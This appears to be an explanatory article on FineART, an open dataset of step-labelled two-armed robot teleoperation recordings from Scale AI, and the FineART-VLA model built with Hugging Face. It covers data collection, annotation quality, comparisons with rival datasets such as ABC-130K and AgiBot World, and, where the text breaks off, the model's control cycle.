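# FineART and FineART-VLA: Scale AI's open robotics dataset and model

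## What did Scale AI and Hugging Face release, and what problem is it meant to solve?

FineART is an open dataset of 40,543 recordings in which people steer a two-armed robot through tasks such as sorting objects, folding textiles and routing cables. Human annotators divided each recording into short steps and described every step in words. The name stands for Fine-Grained Annotated Robotic Trajectory; a trajectory is the path a robot's joints follow during a task. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, released the dataset together with FineART-VLA, a neural network that controls a robot by describing the next step in words and then carrying it out. Scale developed the model with the LeRobot team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets.

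*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026), a research paper posted in September 2026, describes the dataset, the model and the robot trials. A post of the same title on Scale's research blog (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) announced the release on 29 October as the company's first open-source robotics dataset. Anyone can now download the recordings with their labels, the training code, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

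### Authors, software and licences

Eight of the paper's eleven authors list Scale AI as their affiliation, and two, Pepijn Kooijmans and Thomas Wolf, list Hugging Face. The lead authors, Kooijmans and Scale's Jade Choghari, had both co-written the research paper on LeRobot, so they already knew the software well. Broadly, Scale provided the data operation and Hugging Face provided the software. The acknowledgements credit the LeRobot team with part of the program that runs the model on a live robot and lets a person change the instruction while the robot is moving.

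LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source robotics library. *Fine-tune SmolVLA for an SO-101 pick-and-place task on an NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a tutorial by the chip designer Arm, describes LeRobot's three jobs. While a person demonstrates a task, LeRobot records the robot's camera and joint readings, along with the commanded positions, in a standard format. It then trains a model on this data. Finally, it connects the trained model to the robot and repeatedly captures a new observation, gets actions from the model, and sends them to the motors. Because the format is standard, a laboratory that already uses LeRobot can load the recordings from a release like FineART and train on them without writing its own conversion software.

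The licences differ from part to part. Hugging Face's *FineART* page lists the dataset under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell work based on the data as long as they credit the source. The training code is part of the LeRobot library, whose project page, Hugging Face's *LeRobot*, lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. That licence covers code and does not settle the terms for model weights. For EVO1, a different robot model, Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* refers users to the original model's own pages for the licences of weights and data. FineART-VLA's weights are derived from π0.5, a robot model by the company Physical Intelligence, so anyone planning a product based on them should likewise check the terms of both models first.

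### Scale AI and its interest in the result

Scale AI began as a data-labelling company, which organises people to produce and annotate the examples that AI models learn from. Meta owns a 49% non-voting stake, for which it paid $14.3 billion, according to a December newswire item, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The deal valued Scale at $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, a co-founder and former chief executive, chairs the company and is also Meta's chief AI officer. The same item lists Meta as a Scale customer, along with the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense.

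Scale has been changing direction in the months around the release. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported the appointment of a new chief executive in July and described it as a turn towards selling AI to enterprises. In early December Scale confirmed that it had cut jobs in its frontier data team, which helps AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Google refine their models. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) put the number at dozens, citing a person familiar with the matter, and quoted a spokesperson who said that Scale was still investing in that business.

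Robotics is a newer market for a labelling company. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reported in November on Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers that hires gig workers to film themselves doing physical work. The startup says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories. Scale's own robotics effort already has the basic parts of a business. The FineART paper thanks operators, hardware engineers, developers of annotation software and three people for "go-to-market support", which usually means help bringing a product to customers.

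The announcement makes the commercial purpose fairly plain. Choghari and colleagues point to a LeRobot command that divides readers' own recordings into labelled steps, then give a Scale contact address for anyone who wants "larger-scale and higher-quality annotations". FineART is based on the claim that robots learn better when people describe each step of a demonstration, and Scale can sell that work. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the comparisons behind the claim, though not to dismiss it. Another reason is that three of the people whom the paper thanks for running data collection also helped to run the robot trials. Open data and weights make that scrutiny easier, since other groups can repeat the training or test the model on their own robots.

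### How robots learn from people

Assembly-line robots traditionally repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, which works when every part arrives in the same place. This method works badly at a kitchen table, where a plate may lie anywhere and a towel may be crumpled differently each time. In much current research, robots therefore learn from examples instead.

A common way to produce the examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot. The operator moves a set of controls, the robot's arms follow, and a computer records the robot's state and camera images (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Many set-ups, including the one used for FineART, pair "leader" arms, which the operator moves by hand, with "follower" arms that copy them. Each recorded attempt at a whole task is called an episode.

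During training, the computer gives the model the camera images and joint positions from one moment in an episode, and the model predicts the next movements, for example as a set of joint angles. The computer compares the prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many such corrections, the model tends to move as the operator would have in a similar situation. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, a type of imitation learning.

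The model also needs language to follow instructions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on huge collections of images and text. *SmolVLA* (2025), a paper by researchers at Hugging Face and several partners, explains that such a network is a strong starting point for a robot because it already encodes a good deal about how things look and what words mean. However, it hasn't been trained to move an arm.

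That experience comes in stages. Pre-training comes first and gives a model general abilities from large, mixed data. Fine-tuning comes last and is a short round of training on a modest number of episodes from a particular robot or task. Scale built FineART for mid-training, the stage between the two. Choghari and colleagues took π0.5, which had already been through general training on robot data, and trained it further on FineART. Other users can then fine-tune the resulting model for their own robots.

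Researchers do not all use "mid-training" to mean the same stage. *EmbodiedMidtrain* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2026) places it earlier than FineART does, between the training of a vision-language model and its first training as a VLA. The paper found that robot training examples occupy compact regions, largely separate from the much broader data used to train vision-language models, and it uses mid-training to address that mismatch. FineART's starting model could already control robots, and mid-training gives it more practice, on longer tasks and with more detailed language.

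### Why the data are scarce

Language models had a head start because people had been writing for their own purposes for centuries, and developers could collect that text from the internet. Potter says GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2020, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Each passage also provides many training examples, since the model can predict what follows at any point in it.

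No comparable stock exists for robots. Folding a shirt at home doesn't produce a record of joint angles, so someone has to make each recording on purpose, with a working robot and a person at the controls. An hour of recorded movement takes at least an hour of that person's time. According to Potter, the biggest drawback of teleoperation is probably its expense. Operators also often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

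Teleoperation is still widely used because it records movements the robot has actually made, so the data match what the robot can physically do. Video of human hands, like the footage Memories.ai collects, can be recorded without a robot, but it contains no commands for a robot's joints, and developers have to make up for that in other ways. However, teleoperation recordings from one robot do not transfer cleanly to another, because robots can differ in arm length, where the arms are mounted and where the cameras point.

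When each hour costs this much, it makes sense to ask how much a model can learn from it. FineART provides more hours and also adds information to the hours already recorded.

### One instruction for several minutes of movement

Choghari and colleagues illustrate the missing information with the task "unpack the box". A person easily divides this task into opening the box with a box cutter, unfolding the flaps, and removing the items. But an open robot model has often learned from recordings labeled only with the instruction for the whole task.

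Suppose an operator takes three minutes to unpack the box while the cameras record 30 images a second, the rate used for FineART. The episode then contains 5,400 moments, each of which can serve as a training example. With a single label, they all carry the instruction "unpack the box", even though the correct action is first to cut the tape, then to push a flap outwards, and near the end to lift something out. The instruction doesn't indicate which step the model is on, so that information has to come from the images and the joint positions.

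The current camera images often show what has already happened in a task. An open box looks different from a closed one, and a model can learn to respond to the difference. Choghari and colleagues are therefore making a slightly too strong general claim when they write that models which go straight from instruction and image to action have "no way to track progress" through a task of several minutes. Tracking progress is difficult when two stages look alike. A box whose tape has just been cut may differ from a sealed one by a thin line, seen from above in an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. FineART-VLA, like the model it is based on, receives only the current images and joint positions, with no record of the previous minute, so it may go on cutting if it mistakes the cut box for a sealed one.

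Such mistakes add up over a long task. FineART's episodes contain about 13 labelled steps on average. If a robot completed each step 95% of the time and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish a 13-step task in only about 51% of attempts (0.95^13). At 99% per step, it would finish about 88%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real robots can sometimes recover from errors and steps differ in difficulty, but they show why a model that looks competent at short tasks can still often fail at long ones.

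Whole-task labels may also lead a model to neglect language. If a particular table and box always appear with the same instruction, the model can predict the operator's movements from the image alone, so training does little to make it use the words. With step labels, the same table and box appear with different instructions at different moments, each tied to a different movement.

Like Scale's researchers, a group at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba finds the usual labels too coarse. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that robot datasets usually pair movements with only a description of the goal. These descriptions leave out how the robot should carry out the task: which arm should act, from which direction it should approach, and which part of the object it should touch. FineART's labels mainly cover the order of the work and the identity of the objects. Both groups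 believe the recordings contain much more than their captions convey.

Researchers had already tried to supply the missing steps. Some systems use two models, one that plans the steps in language and another that moves the arms. Others generate the steps only while the robot is working, which leaves the training recordings unlabelled. Choghari and colleagues object that neither approach gives a single model step-by-step guidance throughout its training.

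They address this by labeling each step of a task, which they call a subtask, in the dataset. Each label gives a short description of the subtask and its start and end times in the episode. For example, the label might be "open the box with the box cutter" during the minute when the operator cuts the tape, then change to "unfold the flaps" when the operator's hand moves to the cardboard. They train the model both to name the current subtask from the images and the whole-task instruction, and to produce the movements for a given subtask. On the robot, the same network generates a subtask and then the movements to carry it out. A person can override its choice by typing in a different subtask.

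## What does the dataset contain, and how was it made?

FineART contains 1,718 hours of recordings, all with step labels. Operators steered the robot through 151 tasks in 40,543 episodes, which annotators divided into 533,913 subtasks. One operator working forty hours a week would need about 43 weeks to record this much, not counting the time to set up the table between attempts.

The totals that Choghari and colleagues report are consistent with each other. The dataset has 185,534,500 frames, each showing one moment from all four cameras. At the recording rate of 30 frames a second, that is about 6.18 million seconds, or 1,718 hours. The 40,543 episodes therefore average 152.5 seconds each, which matches the published mean. Each episode has about 13 subtasks, so an average subtask lasts a little under 12 seconds.

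Most recordings are shorter than these averages because a small number of long ones, some over ten minutes, raise the mean. The median episode lasts about two minutes and the median subtask 8.6 seconds. The total also includes roughly 53 hours, or about 3.1% of the frames, in which the robot is idle. Choghari and colleagues left those frames out when they trained their model.

The 151 tasks range in size from a few dozen episodes to, in the researchers' words, "tens of thousands". A task with 10,000 episodes would take up a quarter of the dataset, so a few tasks must account for a large part of the recordings. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how much practice a model gets at any one of them. In training, the researchers partly corrected for this imbalance by sampling the small tasks more often than their share of the frames.

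### One kind of robot, at a table

Every recording comes from the same kind of robot, the Trossen Stationary AI. Choghari and colleagues also call it ALOHA, a name researchers use for a family of low-cost two-armed robots. The two follower arms, which copy the operator's movements, face each other across a table. Each arm ends in a gripper with a rated payload of 1 kilogram, enough for a cup, a towel or a screwdriver but not a full saucepan.

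Four Intel RealSense D405 cameras film the work. A bird's-eye camera shows the whole table from above. A worm's-eye camera films from a low angle, which makes it easier to see whether two objects are touching. The other two are mounted on the robot's wrists, so each has a close view of whatever its gripper is about to grasp, even when the arm blocks the view from above. FineART-VLA uses only the bird's-eye and wrist views, but the dataset includes the worm's-eye video for training other models.

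The robot's controller updates the arms 50 times a second, and the system logs the joint positions 300 times a second. The released data have only one row for each video frame, and the training settings list 14 numbers per frame for the robot's state: seven joint and gripper positions for each arm. At 30 rows a second, the release appears to keep about one joint reading in ten. That makes little difference for moving a cup to a shelf, but it could matter to someone studying what happens when a peg hits the rim of a hole, since that contact may last only a few hundredths of a second. The paper describes no force or touch sensors, so a model has to infer contact from the images and the joint positions.

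The video has also lost some detail. The cameras recorded at 1280×720 pixels, but on the dataset's Hugging Face page Choghari and colleagues list the video at 640×360, a quarter as many pixels, and the training settings give the same size. This makes little difference to FineART-VLA, which shrinks every image to 224×224 anyway. But a group that wants to train a model on higher-resolution images, perhaps for threading a cable through a small clip, cannot recover the missing detail from this release.

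Choghari and colleagues acknowledge that using a single robot platform is a limitation. A model trained only on these recordings learns every task with the same pair of arms, placed the same way around a table. The researchers present households and workplaces as the goal, but the robot has a fixed base, so FineART has no examples of a robot carrying a dish from one room to another or moving around a large object to reach its far side.

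### Operators, annotators and auditors

Operators recorded the episodes, a separate team of annotators described them, and a third team of auditors checked a sample of the descriptions. The annotators wrote the descriptions from scratch, without a vision-language model.

The operators and annotators are separate because an operator knows what a movement was meant to achieve and may describe the intention instead of the result. For example, an operator who reaches for a blue cup and knocks it over might still label that moment "pick up the blue cup", while someone who has only the recording is more likely to notice that the cup fell. In the paper's acknowledgements, Choghari and colleagues thank different operations staff for collection and for annotation, which is consistent with this separation. They do not list the auditors as a group.

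Each episode has labels at two levels. A demonstration label summarises the whole episode and comes with notes on how well the operator carried out the task and whether the attempt succeeded. Subtask labels cover consecutive stretches of the recording that don't overlap. Annotators wrote the subtask labels as free text, without a template or a fixed list of phrases.

The following episode is invented, and shorter than most real ones, but it has the same structure. An operator spends 60 seconds on the task "put the stationery in the pencil case and place it on the tray". The demonstration label repeats this in a sentence and records a successful attempt. An annotator then divides the minute into five steps:

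| Time | Subtask label | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–11.0 s | open the blue pencil case | 330 |
| 11.0–23.5 s | put the yellow pencil in the blue pencil case | 375 |
| 23.5–37.0 s | put the white eraser in the blue pencil case | 405 |
| 37.0–48.0 s | close the blue pencil case | 330 |
| 48.0–60.0 s | place the blue pencil case on the left tray | 360 |

This format is slightly awkward for a robot with two arms because only one label can apply at a time. While the right gripper lowers the eraser, the left one may be holding the pencil case open, so the annotator has to fit both actions into one sentence or leave one out.

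### How reliable are the labels?

Choghari and colleagues write that the auditors checked a "statistically significant sample" and that the process ensures accurate, complete and consistent annotations. They do not report the size of the sample, the number of mistakes in it, or how often two annotators working separately on the same episode would agree, so readers have to take the claim of accuracy on trust.

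Even if only 2% of the subtask labels were wrong, the dataset would contain about 10,700 faulty labels. An average episode has about 12 boundaries between steps, and if the annotator placed each one half a second late, about 4% of all frames would carry the previous step's label. Both examples are hypothetical. A model can probably tolerate some errors, since it learns from the pattern across many examples, but a user would want to know whether the real error rate is closer to 1% or 10%.

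In the training settings, Choghari and colleagues call their data the "task-label-repaired release". This suggests that someone found and fixed faults in the whole-task labels of an earlier version. It is reassuring that the labels seem to have been checked, but the phrase doesn't specify what the faults were.

Software could have done the same job far more cheaply. LeRobot's automatic labelling command shows each episode to a vision-language model, which describes the episode and then divides it into steps. Hugging Face's *Extensive Language Support in LeRobot Dataset* (2026) puts the computing cost of labelling a hundred 30-second episodes from one camera at roughly $1.20. At that rate, labelling all of FineART would cost about $2,500.

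The results are not very accurate. Hugging Face's developers tested the command on WGO-Bench, a public benchmark of 100 episodes that people had divided into 743 steps. It scored 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the software finds exactly the same steps as the people did. When one of its steps matched a human one, the two descriptions agreed 61% of the time. Its main weakness was in deciding where one step ends and the next begins, which is also what makes labelling by hand so slow. The developers add that human annotators do not always agree either, so FineART's labels should be much better than the automatic ones, but not perfect.

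### Changing the objects and their positions

If the same red cup always stood in the same spot, a model could learn to reach for the spot and ignore the cup. To try to prevent this, Choghari and colleagues had each operator switch to a new set of objects after every five episodes of a task. Before each episode, someone also moved and turned the objects so that no arrangement occurred twice.

The five-episode rule implies about 8,100 changes of objects over 40,543 episodes. The same towel could presumably reappear later with different objects, but a model trained on these recordings still cannot succeed by memorising one layout and has to use the cameras to find what it needs.

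The rules apply only to what is on the table. Choghari and colleagues describe no similar rotation of rooms, tables or lighting, which all change when a robot moves from a data-collection site to someone's kitchen. Training on FineART may therefore help a model handle new objects more than it helps with new surroundings.

### What the robot spends its time doing

Most of the dataset consists of moving things and putting them where they belong. Choghari and colleagues drew up a vocabulary of 31 leading verbs, grouped them into seven kinds of manipulation, and counted the hours for each:

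| Kind of work | What it involves | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and organising | putting objects where they belong | 753.5 | 43.9% |
| Pick-and-place | moving an object from one place to another | 572.7 | 33.3% |
| Textiles | folding and spreading cloth | 126.0 | 7.3% |
| Tool use | assembling things with a tool | 111.9 | 6.5% |
| Cables | guiding flexible objects along a path | 59.4 | 3.5% |
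| Alignment | bringing parts into line while they touch | 50.8 | 3.0% |
| Insertion | fitting a part into a tight opening | 43.7 | 2.5% |

The first two rows add up to 1,326.2 hours, or 77.2% of the total. The other five account for the remaining 391.8 hours. The researchers call these five contact-rich because success depends on what happens while the robot presses, pulls or slides one thing against another. Each is hard for a different reason. For example, cloth can crumple into an almost unlimited number of shapes, and an insertion can fail from an error of a few millimetres that would be harmless when dropping a sponge into a bin.

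Choghari and colleagues deliberately gave most of the hours to a small set of movements that recur in many tasks, because they argue that a model needs many examples of a basic movement before it can perform it reliably. They added the contact-rich work to train finer control and to test whether what the model learns from simple movements carries over to harder ones. In their robot trials, a model trained without the contact-rich tasks succeeded less often overall. The mix is sensible for mid-training, where the aim is a model that others can later adapt. Simple tasks are probably also quicker to set up and record, though the researchers don't give that as a reason.

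When the researchers classified whole tasks for those trials, 106 of the 151 counted as pick-and-place or sorting. These tasks contained 71.0% of the frames in which the robot was active, about six percentage points below the 77.2% in the breakdown by hours. There are too few idle frames to explain the difference, but it may arise because contact-rich tasks also contain simple steps. For example, an operator who folds a towel may first have to pick it up and later put it on a pile.

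Insertion, the smallest category, still has 43.7 hours of data, equal to about 1,030 episodes of average length. But those hours cover many different movements, from putting a flower in a vase to hanging a tool on a pegboard, so there is far less training data for each of them than for picking up a cup.

### Counting the objects

Choghari and colleagues report 657 distinct classes of object, including food, clothing, containers, tools, electronics, toiletries and toys. They got this figure by counting words in the subtask labels with a rule-based program, not by making an inventory of the physical objects.

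The program corrects spelling mistakes and then picks out the phrases that name things. From "the small red cups", it keeps the singular main noun, "cup", as the object class and stores "small" and "red" separately as descriptions. If the main noun is too general, the program also keeps the word before it, so "chess piece" is its own class. It discards expressions that do not refer to objects, such as pronouns, measurements and parts of the robot.

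This count can understate or overstate the physical variety of the objects. Fifty different mugs count as one class if every annotator writes "mug", while a single mug counts as two if some annotators write "cup". The program also makes mistakes, such as extracting "form" as an object from the phrase "to form a loop". Choghari and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how precisely annotators name things. The figure of 657 shows that the recordings cover a wide range of everyday objects, but it is not a count of the things the robot handled.

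The same program analysed the annotators' wording. Colour words accompany 81.1% of mentions of objects, and position words, such as "left", accompany 14.8%. The half-million subtask labels contain 110,299 different wordings, so each occurs just under five times on average. This variety should make it harder for a model to rely on a few stock phrases.

Precise wording matters most when two similar objects are on the table. When the objects belong to the same class, the annotators' words distinguish them 81.4% of the time. In the rest, a label like "pick up the cup" could refer to either cup. The recording still shows which cup the operator took, but the wording doesn't help the model connect the instruction with that choice.

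### How the labels are stored

Users load FineART with LeRobotDataset, LeRobot's standard format for robot recordings. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, they can also stream the data without downloading it first, which helps those without room to store 1,718 hours of video from four cameras.

Until recently, the LeRobot format had room for only one sentence per episode, the instruction for the whole task. FineART needs more than that. LeRobot's developers have since added two optional text columns, `language_persistent` and `language_events`, to the tables that hold the data for each frame.

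According to Hugging Face's *Annotation Pipeline*, `language_persistent` is for information that stays true for a while, such as the current subtask or a numbered plan. `language_events` is for things specific to a single frame, such as a person interrupting the robot with a new request, or a question about what the camera shows at that instant. FineART's step labels are in `language_persistent` because a subtask lasts for seconds.

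Each entry in that column has a text, a type (here "subtask") and a start time. It needs no end time because it applies until the next entry of the same type begins. In the invented pencil-case episode, the five entries would begin at 0.0, 11.0, 23.5, 37.0 and 48.0 seconds. To label the frame at 30.0 seconds, the software finds the latest subtask that began at or before that time. This is "put the white eraser in the blue pencil case", which begins at 23.5 seconds and ends at 37.0 seconds, when the next entry begins.

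The column repeats an episode's whole list of entries on every frame because Hugging Face's developers wanted to avoid delays during training. The software picks frames at random from across the dataset, and if each episode's labels were in a separate file, it would have to open that file as well for every frame it picked. The repetition takes up almost no space, because the file format stores the list once and replaces each copy with a short reference. The column takes up at most a few tens of kilobytes per episode.

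The labels are stored in these tables, separately from the video files, so other groups can change them without altering the recordings. They can correct a wrong colour word by editing one entry, or write a new set of labels for the same 40,543 episodes with finer steps, such as separate labels for grasping the eraser and letting it go.

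## Is FineART the largest open robot dataset with step labels?

AgiBot World, released in March 2025, is probably larger by labelled hours. It has 2,976 hours of recordings with step descriptions, compared with FineART's 1,718. However, AgiBot World's licence forbids commercial use. FineART has the most labelled hours of the robot datasets compared below that allow commercial use, about 11% more than ABC-130K, which has the second most.

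Choghari and colleagues word their claim in three ways. They first call FineART "the largest subtask-annotated manipulation dataset to date", then the largest subtask-annotated robot dataset as far as they know, and in their conclusion the largest open-source one. Each wording compares FineART with a different set of datasets. The first is the broadest, because people can record manipulation with handheld grippers and no robot. The last depends on what a licence must allow for a dataset to count as open-source.

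"Largest" is also ambiguous because it could refer to total hours recorded, number of episodes, hours with step labels, or number of labels. FineART leads on few of these measures.

### The comparison with ABC-130K

In the paper's table of nine open datasets, FineART is far from the largest overall. MT-Opt, an early single-arm dataset, has 5,556 hours, and Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many kinds of robot, has over a million episodes. FineART ranks seventh by number of episodes, partly because its episodes are long.

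According to the table, seven of the other eight datasets have no step labels. One of the seven was recently released by the research institute Ai2 as part of its MolmoAct2 robot-model project. It has 720 hours of recordings from the two-armed YAM robot, in 34,500 episodes covering 28 tasks. ABC-130K is the only dataset in the table besides FineART that has step labels.

ABC-130K also comes from YAM robots, with two arms mounted side by side on a table. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 134,806 teleoperated episodes of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours, about twice as many as FineART. Only 1,552 of those hours (44%) have step labels, while all of FineART's do.

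FineART therefore leads by 166 labelled hours. However, the download page for XDOF's *ABC-130k* lists 42,980 labelled episodes, about 6% more than FineART has. That gap is too small to matter much, since the page's overall totals also differ from the paper's by a few percent.

The page doesn't give the total number of labels, but the length of the steps allows an estimate. Choghari and colleagues found that the median step lasts 3.5 seconds in ABC-130K and 8.6 seconds in FineART. FineART's mean step lasts 11.6 seconds, about 1.35 times its median. If the same ratio holds for ABC-130K, its mean step lasts about 4.7 seconds, and its 1,552 labelled hours contain about 1.2 million steps, more than twice FineART's 533,913.

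The estimate is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact ratio. ABC-130K would have fewer labels than FineART only if its steps lasted more than 10.5 seconds on average, three times their median. That would require some extremely long steps or large unlabeled gaps in the recordings.

Labelled hours are a fairer measure of a dataset's size than the number of labels, because an annotator can divide the same recording into more steps. For example, "put the cup on the shelf" could be one label, or two if the grasp and the placement are labelled separately. The arms move at similar speeds in both datasets, so ABC-130K's steps are shorter mainly because each covers less of the work. Its labels often describe a single action, such as "grab", "pass" or "flatten", while FineART's more often cover a sequence, such as stacking or removing something.

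### AgiBot World

AgiBot World is missing from both the FineART paper's table and its reference list. The omission is surprising because Allshire and colleagues, whose dataset is FineART's main point of comparison, describe AgiBot World in their own paper as 3,000 hours of data from a two-armed robot that costs $30,000.

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), a technical report by the AgiBot World team, gives exact totals of 1,001,552 trajectories and 2,976.4 hours, covering 217 tasks. Operators used virtual-reality controllers or a motion-capture system to steer about 100 identical robots, each with two arms on a wheeled base. They worked in a 4,000-square-metre facility whose settings included homes, shops and restaurants. The team says that each episode has a description of the whole task and of every step, and that human annotators made the labels.

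The data files are consistent with this. The documentation for *AgiBotWorld-Alpha*, AgiBot World's smaller first release, shows that each episode has a list of steps, each with a start frame, an end frame, a sentence and the name of a skill. In the example, the robot picks up an onion from a supermarket shelf in frames 0 to 435 and puts it in a plastic bag by frame 619. At the time of that release, the developers had not yet published some of the text.

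The project's code page, OpenDriveLab's *AgiBot World Colosseo*, lists 1 March 2025 as the release date of the full dataset, called Beta. A user's copy of some Beta records, *test repo 3*, has the step descriptions filled in, such as "Retrieve shiitake mushroom from the shelf," with start and end frames.

A few sample records can't establish that all of AgiBot World's million trajectories have complete labels. But even if only 58% of its hours were labeled by step, it would still have more step-labeled hours than FineART.

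The number of episodes is less certain. Dividing the hours by the number of trajectories gives an average of 10.7 seconds, but the technical report describes a typical trajectory as about 30 seconds long. The million trajectories may therefore be steps or other short segments rather than whole attempts at a task. Either way, if the labels are complete, AgiBot World has at least a million labelled steps, nearly twice as many as FineART.

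Choghari and colleagues call ABC-130K the only earlier dataset from a single type of robot with timed step descriptions. AgiBot World contradicts this narrower claim too, because it had such descriptions more than a year before ABC-130K came out.

### Other datasets with step labels

Galaxea Open-World is much smaller. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023, since updated), a survey, describes it as about 500 hours of recordings from the Galaxea R1 Lite, a two-armed mobile robot. The dataset has 100,000 episodes, averaging 18 seconds each, with step labels. Its licence is non-commercial, according to *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a study that used 87 of the recordings. Choghari and colleagues cite the paper that introduced Galaxea, but they discuss its model and leave the dataset out of their table.

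The table also omits the *WorldEngine Bimanual Dataset for Post-training*, which has about 923 hours of recordings from YAM robots. Its 90 tasks range from plugging in USB cables to solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Of its 50,266 episodes, 45,933 have step labels. That is more labelled episodes than FineART has, though they average only about a minute. Its developers estimate that the step boundaries are accurate to within about half a second.

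| Dataset | Robot | Total hours | Labelled hours | Labelled episodes | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | AgiBot G1, mobile | 2,976 | up to 2,976 | up to 1,001,552 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| FineART | ALOHA, fixed | 1,718 | 1,718 | 40,543 | CC BY 4.0 |
| ABC-130K | YAM, fixed | 3,553 | 1,552 | 42,980 | Apache 2.0 |
| WorldEngine | YAM | 923 | about 840 | 45,933 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Galaxea Open-World | R1 Lite, mobile | about 500 | about 500 | about 100,000 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |

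The figure of 840 hours for WorldEngine assumes that its labelled episodes are as long as the others.

Newer robot datasets with step labels have not overtaken FineART in size. *RoboQuest* (2026), posted in October, describes 5,000 episodes totalling 366 hours, with about 20 labelled steps in each. Its episodes average 4.4 minutes, longer than FineART's, but they follow scripted routines instead of a human operator's movements. AGIBOT has begun releasing AgiBot World 2026, the successor to its AgiBot dataset, in five phases. The company says the first phase contains "hundreds of hours", with labels for steps and skills. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), from November, also has timed step captions, but for first-person recordings of people rather than robots.

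Recordings made with handheld devices are a bigger problem for the broadest version of the claim. A person makes them by doing the task with a pair of handheld grippers fitted with cameras, without a robot. *YUBI* (2026) describes 54,560 hours of such recordings, divided into short actions. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes over 20,000 hours with written descriptions and step boundaries. Its developers have released a part called HiFi-UMI-2K. If the name stands for 2,000 hours, that part alone is larger than FineART. These recordings show manipulation, so they count against "largest manipulation dataset", but they contain no movements of a robot's own joints.

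### Which version of the claim holds

FineART has the most labelled hours of any open-source dataset in the table, by the usual definition of open source, which requires a licence that allows commercial use. ABC-130K also meets this definition but has fewer labelled hours. AgiBot World, Galaxea and WorldEngine have licences marked "NC", which do not allow commercial use. A university laboratory that only wants to do research could still use AgiBot World, which has more step-labelled data than FineART, but a company developing a product could not.

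FineART could lose this lead quickly. ABC-130K has about 2,000 hours without step labels, and labelling 170 of those would put it ahead. XDOF stores the dataset's labels in separate files so that people can extend them without changing the recordings.

Software can also write step labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the step descriptions in *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), another dataset from two-armed mobile robots. Such labels can be inconsistent. *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* gave GPT-5.5 the same Galaxea recordings and instructions three times, and all three answers agreed in 87.4% of cases. A ranking by labelled hours counts software-written labels the same as FineART's, which people wrote from scratch.

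Choghari and colleagues have better support for their claim that FineART is the only dataset that combines two-armed work, episodes of several minutes, and step labels throughout. None of the other teleoperated datasets in the table above has all three. ABC-130K lacks labels for more than half its hours, and the episodes in AgiBot World, WorldEngine and Galaxea are much shorter.

### How the labels differ in wording

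The clearest difference between FineART and ABC-130K is in what the annotators wrote. Choghari and colleagues ran the same rule-based program on the step labels of both datasets:

| Measure | FineART | ABC-130K |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of objects that include a colour | 81.1% | under 0.01% |
| Mentions of objects that include a position | 14.8% | 0.80% |
| Different step descriptions | 110,299 | 7,977 |
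| Different expressions for objects | 23,589 | 534 |
| Cases where the label distinguishes two objects of the same class | 81.4% | 44.0% |

If ABC-130K has about 1.2 million labels, each of its descriptions occurs about 150 times on average, compared with about five times in FineART. Training on ABC-130K therefore repeats the same few thousand sentences, and the resulting model may follow differently worded instructions less reliably.

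Part of the gap comes from the tasks. T-shirt folding takes up about 269 of ABC-130K's labelled hours, or 17%. An annotator has little reason to mention the colour of the only shirt on the table, but does need to record whether it is crumpled or flat. ABC-130K's labels describe the state and shape of objects more often than FineART's do.

The annotators' habits also matter, and Choghari and colleagues apply their caveat about the object count to this comparison too. In ABC-130K, fewer than one mention in 10,000 includes a colour, which is hard to explain by the objects alone. One of the tasks that Allshire and colleagues used to test their models was sorting green and yellow LEGO bricks into containers of the right colour. ABC-130K's annotators were probably following a convention that left colours out.

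The same applies to the names of objects. FineART's labels include more kinds of food, clothing and tools, among other things, while ABC-130K's include more kinds of decoration. But ABC-130K's annotators sometimes used catch-all names such as "personal item" or "product", each of which could cover dozens of things. These names account for about 95% of the ABC-130K mentions that the program could not assign to a category, so the comparison can't show that FineART's operators handled a wider variety of objects.

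The labels' wording matters for teaching a model to follow instructions, whatever the reason for it. When two similar objects are on the table, more than half of ABC-130K's labels don't specify which one the operator took, compared with fewer than one in five of FineART's.

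## How does the model turn an instruction into movement?

FineART-VLA writes a subtask, then produces commands for the two arms in batches covering up to 1.7 seconds, using new camera images for each batch.

### One control cycle

Partway through the invented pencil-case task, the case is open and the pencil and eraser are still on the table. At this point, the model receives the task text, the bird's-eye image, the two wrist images and the 14 joint and gripper positions.

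The backbone, the largest part of the network, processes the images and text and writes a subtask, such as "put the yellow pencil in the blue pencil case". Like any language model, it writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it.

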